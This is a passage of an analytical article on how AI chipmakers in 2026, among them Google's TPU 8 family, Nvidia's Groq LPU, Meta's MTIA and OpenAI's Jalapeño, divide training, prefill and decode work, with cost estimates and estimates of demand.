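According to Tom's Hardware's *GTC 2026* (2026), Ian Buck, who runs Nvidia's data center computing business, told reporters that Nvidia had "pulled CPX" to concentrate on decode that year, although CPX was "still a good idea". Prefill affects only the wait for the first token, which operators can shorten by adding GPUs, including older ones. Faster decode speeds up every token after that. Lockwood calls CPX canceled, but ServeTheHome points out that Nvidia never officially said so, and Wccftech's *NVIDIA’s Rubin CPX Is Off the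 Roadmap, Replaced by Groq LPUs* suggests it could return with the Feynman generation in 2028.

An LPU has about 500 megabytes of SRAM, which Buck said is seven times faster than HBM. A rack of 256 LPUs holds only 128 gigabytes. A model with a trillion weights, at one byte each, would fill nearly eight racks before the operator stored any KV cache. Buck said that serving such a model on LPUs alone takes dozens of racks.

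Nvidia therefore divides each layer of the model between two kinds of chip. The GPU computes attention and keeps the KV cache in its HBM, which is more than 500 times larger than an LPU's memory. The GPU then sends the result to the LPUs, which hold the experts' weights and do their multiplications, and the LPUs send their output back for the next layer. At Buck's target of 1,000 tokens per second, a model with 61 layers has only about 16 microseconds for each layer, including the transfers in both directions, unless speculative decoding lets it produce several tokens per pass.

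Buck said two LPU racks and one rack of Vera Rubin GPUs could do what had previously taken dozens of LPU racks. Two LPU racks hold 256 gigabytes, which is too little for a trillion weights even at 4 bits each. Either the GPUs also store some of the experts, or Buck was thinking of a smaller model.

The system reached full production in August 2026, and the cloud company Nebius was the first to adopt it. NVIDIA cites a test in which the system generated 3,400 tokens per second with 100,000 tokens of context, four times as fast as the nearest competitor. The model in that test, Gemma 4 31B, has 31 billion weights, which at one byte each would fit in the SRAM of 62 LPUs. The test is weak evidence of how the system would perform on the trillion-weight models that Buck gave as the reason for the design.

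Nvidia doesn't expect the LPU to replace the GPU for most serving. Buck listed chatbots, recommendation systems, deep research and bulk work as the volume market and said Vera Rubin could handle all of it. The LPU is for agents that talk to other agents, with no person setting the pace.

### Two stages of one request

Google's split separates training from serving, while CPX, the LPU and Trainium3SR all divide the work within serving. The table shows which chip does what under each plan.

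| | Pre-training | Prefill | Decode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google, 2026 | TPU 8t | TPU 8i | TPU 8i |
| Nvidia's plan in 2025 | Rubin | Rubin CPX | Rubin |
| Nvidia with Groq, 2026 | Rubin | Rubin | Rubin and Groq 3 |
| Amazon's fastest option, 2026 | Trainium3 | Trainium3 | SRAM chip |

A company can train and serve a model months apart and on different continents, because it only has to copy the finished weights, once for each new version. Post-training is the exception, because the weights change after every round of reinforcement learning.

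Each request needs both prefill and decode, so the chips for the two stages have to be close together and available at the same time. The prefill chips must send the KV cache to the decode chips before decode can start. At 70 kilobytes per token, the cache for a prompt of 400,000 tokens, the size Buck had in mind for agents, is 28 gigabytes. Sending it over a link of 400 gigabits per second takes more than half a second, although a server can hide part of the delay by sending each layer's cache as soon as it is ready.

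A company that buys too many training chips has misjudged its budget for the next year or two, but the right ratio of prefill to decode chips can change within a day as people send different kinds of requests. In the coding sessions that SemiAnalysis recorded, reusing the cache could leave as few as about 1,400 tokens of a typical input to prefill. A rack of CPX chips bought for long documents might therefore have been mostly idle once most requests came from coding agents. This makes Nvidia's decision to withdraw CPX look sensible, although Nvidia didn't mention it at the time.

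Prefill resembles training, so one chip can reasonably do both, as Rubin and Trainium3 do. An operator could also use TPU 8t for prefill, because its peak arithmetic speed is 25 percent higher than TPU 8i's. Hardware for fast decode differs most from a training chip, and Nvidia and Amazon both eventually added it.

### Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI

Microsoft introduced its Maia 200 inference chip in January 2026. According to Microsoft's *Maia 200*, the chip has 216 gigabytes of HBM, 272 megabytes of SRAM and just over 10 petaflops of 4-bit arithmetic. It reads its HBM at 7 terabytes per second, so it can do about 1,430 calculations for each byte it reads. That is closer to TPU 8i (1,174) than to TPU 8t (1,930). The chips are directly linked in groups of four, much like the four on a TPU 8i board.

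Microsoft said it built Maia 200 to lower the cost of generating tokens, and it claimed 30 percent better performance per dollar than the newest hardware it already had. It planned to use the chip to serve OpenAI's models, run reinforcement learning and generate training data. Google likewise assigned post-training to its inference chip, TPU 8i, so both companies concluded that a chip for generating tokens is useful to researchers as well as customers. Microsoft calls Maia 200 part of a mixed fleet and did not announce a training chip alongside it.

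Meta made its first two chips for inference with ranking and recommendation models, which choose the posts and advertisements its users see. In March 2026, Meta's *Four MTIA Chips in Two Years* described four more. MTIA 300 trains recommendation models, MTIA 400 is a general-purpose chip, and MTIA 450 and 500, due in 2027, are mainly for inference with generative models. Meta doubled the memory bandwidth between the 400 and the 450, then raised it another 50% for the 500. The 500's 27.6 terabytes per second (The Decoder, *Meta unveils four generations of custom AI chips to cut inference costs*) is more than three times TPU 8i's bandwidth.

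Meta argues that most GPUs are built for large-scale pre-training, which makes serving models on them more expensive than it needs to be. It prefers to design chips for inference first and also use them for some training, and Meta (2026) says the last three chips will be able to handle all its workloads. According to a news report carried by LexisNexis, Meta has had some success with inference chips but has struggled to make one that can train large generative models. That difficulty may also explain why it starts with inference, whatever its views on specialization.

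OpenAI's first chip, Jalapeño, is the most openly specialized of the three companies' designs. In June 2026 OpenAI (2026) called it "a blank-slate design for modern LLM inference", planned around the programs and traffic of its own products. Axios' *OpenAI fires up "Jalapeño," its first homegrown AI chip* (2026) reported that the first generation was for inference rather than training. Specialization was only part of the motive, because OpenAI also wanted more computing capacity and less dependence on Nvidia. It planned to deploy the first chips by the end of 2026, and by late November SemiAnalysis had results for Jalapeño on its InferenceX benchmark. Roughly half of OpenAI's 2025 compute budget went to research and training, so it will need other companies' chips for a long time.

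### The case for keeping chips flexible

The simplest argument for a general chip is that its owner can move it between jobs. Take the earlier assumption that specialization gives 10 percent more work per dollar. If a training chip could not serve at all, the advantage would disappear once 9 percent of the fleet was of the wrong kind and sat idle. But TPU 8t should decode at about 76 percent of TPU 8i's speed, which makes it about 84 percent as good as a general chip. If m is the share of the fleet doing the job it was not designed for, a specialized fleet matches a general one when

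$$1.10\,(1 - m) + 0.836\,m = 1, \quad \text{so } m \approx 0.38$$

More than a third of Google's chips could therefore be doing the wrong job before a general design would have been better. TPU 8t's slower network for small messages would lower that limit somewhat. The argument for flexibility is strong against a chip that can do only one thing, but much weaker against Google's two chips.

A developer wants the newest chips for its largest training run, but it can still use older training chips to serve models. Buck suggested using older GPUs for prefill, and Google's TPU 8tx, announced in November 2026, also reuses a training chip. Better software can make old chips more valuable too. Buck said Nvidia's engineers made DeepSeek-like models run four times as fast on existing GPUs in four months, after spending 1.2 million GPU-hours on experiments. At around $2 an hour, the computing time would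 have cost $2.4 million, compared with the $500 million assumed earlier for designing a new chip. The engineers' pay would add a good deal to the $2.4 million, but every owner of those GPUs benefits from the work.

Models also change faster than chips. Meta says hardware often reaches production two years after its designers predicted the workload, which may have shifted substantially by then. How much a shift matters depends on what the designers left out of the chip. If diffusion models became dominant, for example, they would need more arithmetic than a decode chip with few multipliers could supply, though TPU 8i could handle it. Larger models are a problem for SRAM chips, because a model with twice as many weights needs twice as many chips to hold them.

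Meta aims to release a new chip about every six months. To work that fast, it builds its chips from separate pieces of silicon that it can upgrade one at a time. Its MTIA 400, 450 and 500 chips fit in the same racks. OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip took nine months to get from initial design to tape-out, when the design goes to the factory, with help from its own models. OpenAI unveiled working samples in June and planned to deploy the chip by the end of the year, so the whole process still takes at least 15 months. If AI shortens that process further, designing a chip for current models will be less risky.

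Finally, developers have to do extra work to make their programs run well on each kind of chip, though companies can share much of the software between designs. AWS says Amazon's Neuron kit works on both Trainium and Inferentia, and Google's compiler supports both of its new TPUs. Nvidia had a harder job with Groq because the LPU came from another company. Nvidia's first version keeps Groq's own links between chips, and Buck said Nvidia's links and 4-bit arithmetic would come only in the next generation.

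### Why large buyers can afford both

A company can also get flexibility from a mix of chips, running steady, predictable work on specialized ones and the rest on GPUs. Matt Garman, who runs AWS, told Bloomberg that some uses suit Trainium best and others suit Nvidia's GPUs, and that AWS wanted to offer both (quoted in Futuriom's *AWS Challenges GPUs with Trainium3* (2025)). Haranas (2026), in *AWS re:Invent CEO Keynote*, reports that AWS will add two million Nvidia GPUs over the next two years. Google also rents Nvidia GPUs to its cloud customers, so it can serve those whose work suits neither TPU.

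This weakens the objection that specialized chips are risky, at least for the largest companies. A small lab that can afford only one kind of hardware has more reason to choose a general chip. Nvidia can also favor training or inference in a general design without splitting it into two chips. Garman said the new Vera Rubin servers are two and a half times as fast as the earlier GB300 servers at inference and nearly twice as fast at training.

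The timing of the announcements supports Google's judgment about serving. Microsoft, Meta, Nvidia, Google, OpenAI and Amazon all announced inference hardware between January and December 2026. Chips take more than a year to develop, so most of these projects must have started before the others were public, and the companies probably responded to the same growth in demand rather than to one another. The companies don't show similar agreement about training. Amazon and Nvidia both sell training chips and still use the same chips for serving.

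| Company | Chip | Intended job | Use by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | TPU 8t | Pre-training | Still "Coming soon" for cloud customers in November |
| Google | TPU 8i | Post-training and serving | Still "Coming soon" for cloud customers in November |
| Amazon | Inferentia2 | Inference | Older services such as Rufus; no known successor |
| Amazon | Trainium3 | Training and inference | Both |
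| Amazon | SRAM chip in Trainium3SR | Decode | Limited preview |
| Nvidia | Rubin GPU | Training and inference | Both |
| Nvidia | Rubin CPX | Prefill | Withdrawn before release |
| Nvidia | Groq 3 LPU | The experts' part of decode | In production since August |
| Microsoft | Maia 200 | Inference | Serving, reinforcement learning and generating training data |
| Meta | MTIA 300 | Training recommendation models | In production |
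| Meta | MTIA 400 | General | Past lab tests in March, on its way to data centers |
| Meta | MTIA 450 and 500 | Generative inference | Due in 2027 |
| OpenAI | Jalapeño | Language model inference | Benchmarked; first deployment planned by the end of 2026 |

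## From two systems to four, August to December 2026

On November 9, 2026, Google added two systems to the two in its eighth generation, without designing another chip. TPU 8i Max puts two TPU 8i chips in one package, for models with very long inputs. TPU 8tx combines the silicon of TPU 8t, the training chip, with the type of network used in TPU 8i and with host processors from AMD. Google sells it mainly for serving. At the time, cloud customers could not yet order any of the four systems. They were ordering TPUs in very large numbers, but they were mostly using Ironwood and older chips.

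| | TPU 8t | TPU 8tx | TPU 8i | TPU 8i Max |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main purpose | Pre-training | Confidential serving, small-scale training | Post-training and serving | Serving with long contexts |
| Silicon | One 8t | One 8t | One 8i | Two 8i |
| Host processor | Google Axion | AMD EPYC | Google Axion | Not stated |
| Network | 3D torus | Boardfly | Boardfly | Not stated |
| Peak 4-bit speed (petaflops) | 12.6 | 12.6 | 10.1 | About 20.2 |
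| HBM bandwidth (GB/s) | 6,528 | Presumably 6,528 | 8,601 | About 17,200 |
| SRAM | 128 MB | Presumably 128 MB | 384 MB | 768 MB |

The figures for TPU 8i Max come from Tom's Hardware's *Google adds two new specialized chips for AI agents and security*, which doubled the figures for TPU 8i. According to TechRadar's *Google turned to AMD Epyc, not its own Axion chips*, ServeTheHome pointed out that both additions are new configurations of existing chips, although the Tom's Hardware headline calls them new chips.

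Reusing the chips makes a new system much cheaper to develop. Google says this modular approach lets it deliver specialized systems in months rather than years. In the earlier example, a $500 million design broke even at 139,000 chips. If a new package or server costs $50 million to develop and each unit saves as much as each chip did in that example, it breaks even at about 14,000 units. Google can therefore afford to build a system for a fairly small group of customers.

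### Two chips in one package

Google designed TPU 8i Max to overcome the "memory wall", the gap between how fast a chip can calculate and how fast it can fetch data, according to ServerNews' *Google представила ИИ-ускорители TPU 8tx и TPU 8i Max* (2026). But the package has twice the arithmetic as well as twice the bandwidth, so the ratio between them stays the same:

$$\frac{20.2 \times 10^{15}\ \text{calculations per second}}{17.2 \times 10^{12}\ \text{bytes per second}} \approx 1{,}174\ \text{calculations per byte}$$

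With dense 4-bit weights, arithmetic still becomes the limit at a batch size of about 290. At smaller batch sizes, the same share of the multipliers sits idle as on TPU 8i. Doubling only the memory bandwidth would have lowered this threshold to about 145.

An operator doesn't get more bandwidth from a given number of chips either. DeepSeek-V3's KV cache for a million tokens of context takes up 70 gigabytes, which a single TPU 8i needs 8.1 milliseconds to read for each new token. Splitting the cache between the two chips of a TPU 8i Max cuts that to 4.1 milliseconds, but so does splitting it between two separate TPU 8i chips.

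The package should help most with communication. Two chips that share a cache have to combine their results in every layer, and inside a package those results travel only a short distance. Ironwood, which has two compute dies, already benefits from a similar arrangement. Ibarra and colleagues describe how Google's software adds up partial results over the fast link between the dies before sending anything to other chips. If TPU 8i Max works the same way, a model spread over 64 chips would involve only 32 packages in the slower exchange between packages. The benefit also depends on whether each package keeps the outside links of both chips. If it has only one chip's worth, each chip gets half the bandwidth to the rest of the system.

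*Google advances agentic AI custom silicon expanding TPU family* (Dotson, 2026) connects the design with Google's work on million-token context windows for Gemini. If both chips keep their eight HBM stacks, the package has 576 gigabytes, enough for eight of the 70-gigabyte caches with no model weights loaded. The 768 megabytes of SRAM hold only about one percent of one cache.

Google also says that TPU 8i Max fits twice the silicon into the same rack space, which gives data centers more computing power per square foot and per watt. The denser packing explains the gain per square foot but not the gain per watt, because twice as many chips use roughly twice the electricity unless the shorter links and shared parts save some. If a data center is limited by power rather than floor space, denser racks let the operator run few additional chips.

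Doubling up also brings Google closer to the bandwidth of newer memory without a new chip. Tom's Hardware lists Nvidia's Rubin GPU, which uses HBM4, at 22 terabytes per second and 50 petaflops of 4-bit arithmetic for inference. TPU 8i Max has 78 percent of that bandwidth and 40 percent of the arithmetic. Rubin can do about 2,270 calculations for each byte it reads, nearly twice as many as TPU 8i Max, so Google's package remains much better balanced for decode. But Google has to buy sixteen stacks of the older HBM for every package, at a time when all memory is expensive.

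### A training chip sold for serving

TPU 8tx is for businesses and governments that want to protect their data even from the people who run the machines. Computers usually encrypt data in storage and on the network but decrypt it in memory to work on it, so someone who controls the machine may be able to read it. AMD's Secure Encrypted Virtualization keeps the host's memory encrypted. Before a TPU can reach the protected memory, the system checks the chip's identity and security settings. AMD says prompts, weights and intermediate data stay encrypted in the host's memory and on the way to the TPU, and that the hardware isolates them while the TPU runs.

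Requests from highly regulated customers helped drive the design, according to EconoTimes' *Google Taps Fifth-Generation AMD EPYC CPUs for Its Confidential TPU 8tx System* (2026). Google has not directly explained why it chose AMD's processors over its own Axion processors. TechRadar suggests that Google already had a trusted system on AMD's hardware, since all of its confidential virtual machines run on AMD or Intel processors.

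The network matters more than the host for the split between training and serving. Google claims that TPU 8tx cuts latency by up to half compared with TPU 8t. It claimed the same gain for Boardfly in April, so most of the reduction probably comes from the network. EconoTimes notes that the announcement gave no test conditions.

TPU 8tx still lacks the Collectives Acceleration Engine. The table adds TPU 8tx to the earlier DeepSeek-V3 example, with the times for one exchange and the total for the 116 that each token needs:

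| System | Time inside the chips (µs) | Time in the network (µs) | Total per token (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPU 8t | 4 | 6 | 1.16 |
| TPU 8tx | 4 | 3 | 0.81 |
| TPU 8i | 0.8 | 3 | 0.44 |

On these numbers, changing the network alone gives TPU 8tx about half of TPU 8i's advantage. When memory bandwidth is the limit, TPU 8tx would decode at about 76 percent of TPU 8i's speed. Testing all three systems would separate the sources of the gain, because the difference between TPU 8t and TPU 8tx would come mainly from the network, and the difference between TPU 8tx and TPU 8i mainly from the chip.

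Google said in April that it had added ports to TPU 8i for Boardfly, which is hard to reconcile with a Boardfly system built on TPU 8t silicon. TPU 8t may already have had the extra ports, in which case the two chips are more alike than Google suggested. Or TPU 8tx may use a version of Boardfly with fewer links per chip.

Either way, Google now sells a chip it designed for pre-training to customers who will use it mainly for inference. How well a system suits a job also depends on its network and host, which Google can still change after the chip is finished.

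The right system also depends on the customer. An AI lab with hundreds of thousands of chips can keep separate fleets for training and serving. A bank with a few hundred may want to fine-tune a model on its own records, use it to train a smaller model, and then serve the smaller one. With separate clusters for training and serving, the bank would have to copy sensitive data between them and would probably leave one idle much of the time. ServerNews reports that TPU 8tx lets customers do this kind of training without moving confidential data between clusters.

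That need for both jobs is probably why Google chose TPU 8t silicon. The choice is a little surprising on speed alone, because the earlier comparison found TPU 8i faster for mixed work once decode takes more than about 38 percent of the time, and a system sold mainly for inference should usually spend more than that on decode. Google evidently decided that its training chip was good enough at serving to be sold for it. In the eighth generation, TPU 8tx comes closest to the single chip for both jobs that Google chose not to build.

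### What customers could order

In April, Google promised cloud customers TPU 8t and TPU 8i later in the year, Tom's Hardware reported in *Google splits its TPU into two chips for the first time*. When Google Cloud updated its product page for the November announcement, with about seven weeks left in the year, it still marked all four systems "Coming soon". Ironwood and Trillium were generally available.

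The original pair, TPU 8t and TPU 8i, was not late by Google's usual standard. On November 9 the chips were still not generally available six and a half months after their announcement, but Ironwood had taken about seven. The two newer systems may take longer. Tom's Hardware reported that Google had given no prices or shipping dates for them by November 12. ServeTheHome linked the choice of AMD processor for TPU 8tx to Google's 2027 schedule for qualification, the testing hardware goes through before deployment, so customers may not get that system until 2027.

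"Coming soon" refers to when ordinary customers can rent the chips. Google could already have been running its own models on them or supplying them to a few large customers.

### Who is buying TPUs

Google says its TPU business has nearly 100 customers, and Vahdat lists frontier labs, trading firms, retailers and universities among them. A university counts the same as Anthropic in that total. The total also can't show whether customers prefer TPU 8t or TPU 8i, because most of them could not yet have used these chips.

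The product page describes three TPU customers. Nuro trains models for driverless vehicles, and Lightricks trains a video model with 13 billion weights. The trading firm Citadel Securities uses Ironwood for quantitative research and says some work runs two to four times faster at 30 percent lower cost. None of these examples involves serving language models at large scale. Google chose them for publicity, so they may not be typical, but at least some outside demand has little to do with chatbots or agents.

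Anthropic matters far more to the total. Ibarra and colleagues say it committed to more than a million TPUs, about 400,000 of them bought outright and 600,000 rented through Google Cloud. They say Anthropic uses TPUs mainly for training but also for inference, and they expect it to use more TPUs than Google DeepMind by 2029.

Anthropic plans to spend far more on TPUs than those million chips cost. Its S-1, the document a company files before selling shares to the public in the United States, ties roughly $400 billion of computing commitments to TPUs, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. At the estimated $1.60 per chip-hour, renting 600,000 chips costs $8.4 billion a year, or $42 billion over five years. Buying the other 400,000 adds about $10 billion. The total is only 13 percent of the $400 billion, so most of the money is presumably for later orders, including eighth-generation chips and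 their successors.

Anthropic, the customer with the largest known TPU commitment, has so far used its TPUs mostly for training, though Parekh may prove right that Google's recent TPU deals matter most for inference. If Anthropic keeps using them mostly for training, it will want a lot of TPU 8t chips. If its own customers keep using more tokens, it may want more TPU 8i chips instead, and its multiyear commitment gives it time to change the balance.

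OpenAI also plans to buy TPUs. The Information reported the plan in *OpenAI, a Longtime Nvidia Customer, Plans to Buy Google’s AI Chips*, citing one unnamed person, but could not learn the terms. A Bloomberg report carried in Deccan Chronicle, *OpenAI Plans to Buy Google’s Chips as Part of Its AI Build-Out* (2026), describes the plan as part of a broader effort to add processing power quickly. OpenAI may therefore buy whatever is available, so the order may not reflect a preference for either design.

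Tom's Hardware reports that Meta has also recently moved to TPUs. Meta has had more success with its own chips for inference than for training, so it would probably use TPUs for training. This is a guess, and Meta could use them for both if it is short of computing power.

Google increasingly sells TPUs for use outside its own buildings. Oracle said in October that it would offer them on its cloud, the first major cloud company other than Google to do so. Mark Lohmeyer, who runs AI and computing infrastructure at Google Cloud, told reporters that selected customers will be able to install TPU 8tx in their own data centers. He argued that TPU 8tx's protections reduce the risk of data center staff accessing sensitive data, even when another company owns the building. If he is right, a lab could run a valuable model on someone else's machines with less fear that the weights would be stolen.

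These sales make it harder to tell what TPUs are used for. When Oracle rents out a chip, Google may know only that Oracle bought it. Parekh cites one analyst's estimate of $138 billion in TPU sales for 2028, which would be about 5.5 million chips at $25,000 each, but the estimate doesn't separate training chips from inference chips.

### How many of each chip

The number of each chip that Google builds would be better evidence of demand than its decision to design two. TPU 8i could pay for itself if it made up about 3 percent of the TPUs projected for 2026, so Google could have had good reason to design it whether it expected to make 5 percent or 60 percent of its TPUs for inference. But each additional chip costs many thousands of dollars, which gives Google a strong reason to order only as many of each as it expects to need.

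The suppliers' results don't show that mix, even though Broadcom works on TPU 8t and MediaTek leads on TPU 8i. Broadcom's AI revenue also includes Ironwood, which does both jobs, and heise online says the company is involved in AI chips for all the largest cloud companies. MediaTek's total includes phone processors. Even if both companies reported their TPU revenue separately, it wouldn't show how many of each chip Google had bought, because the prices would differ. If MediaTek charged 30 percent less per chip than Broadcom, equal revenue would mean that Google had bought 43 percent more TPU 8i chips than TPU 8t chips.

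Packaging orders are a more direct guide. The table combines TrendForce's December 2025 figures for MediaTek's CoWoS wafers with The Next Web's projections for all TPUs. It assumes the wafers already booked were for 2026 and that each yields 10 to 20 finished chips.

| | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Wafers for MediaTek | 20,000 | Up to 150,000 |
| Chips from those wafers | 200,000–400,000 | 1.5–3 million |
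| Projected TPUs of all models | 4.3 million | 10 million |
| MediaTek's share | 5–9% | 15–30% |

If these numbers are roughly right, TPU 8i will make up a small part of Google's output in its first year and a growing part in its second. The small first-year share would be surprising if Google had given the inference chip to the cheaper supplier because it expected to need more inference chips. But MediaTek booked its wafers before demand rose in 2026 and may have booked more since. By 2027, some of its wafers could also be for a later TPU. A low share for TPU 8i in 2026 doesn't mean that few of Google's chips are for serving, because many of the others are Ironwoods, which can also serve models.

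Another rough estimate concerns TPU 8t. By Epoch AI's figures, Broadcom's TPU shipments in the third quarter of 2026 rose 65 percent in number and doubled in computing power, so the average chip was about 21 percent faster than in the second. Suppose the second quarter's chips were all Ironwoods and the third quarter's were a mixture of Ironwood and TPU 8t. TPU 8t is about 37 percent faster at 8-bit arithmetic, so it would have made up

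$$\frac{0.21}{0.37} \approx 57\%$$

of Broadcom's shipments in the third quarter. If Epoch counted TPU 8t's 4-bit speed instead, the share would be only about 12 percent. It could even be zero if Broadcom was still replacing older chips with Ironwood. The estimate gives no ratio of TPU 8t to TPU 8i, because MediaTek's chips are not in it, but it suggests that Google may have been receiving TPU 8t in quantity before cloud customers could rent it.

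SemiAnalysis estimates TPU 8t and TPU 8i separately in its Accelerator Model, which is available to paying clients and also tracks Anthropic's and Google's total TPU shipments by quarter. Separate estimates for the two chips are much more relevant to the question than customer counts or total sales.

Even an exact count would need adjusting, because neither chip does only one job. Suppose Google builds a million of each, puts 200,000 of the TPU 8t chips into TPU 8tx systems that spend three-quarters of their time serving, and uses the TPU 8i chips for post-training 30 percent of the time. Serving then takes up the equivalent of 150,000 TPU 8t chips and 700,000 TPU 8i chips, or about 43 percent of the total instead of half.

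New orders can also differ from how a buyer uses its whole fleet. If Anthropic bought TPU 8t for its next training run, it could move some of its Ironwoods to answering users' requests. Google would record an order for training chips, although much of the added capacity would go to serving. And while chips are scarce, customers may take whichever they can get, so the mix of orders will partly reflect how much packaging capacity Broadcom and MediaTek booked a year earlier.
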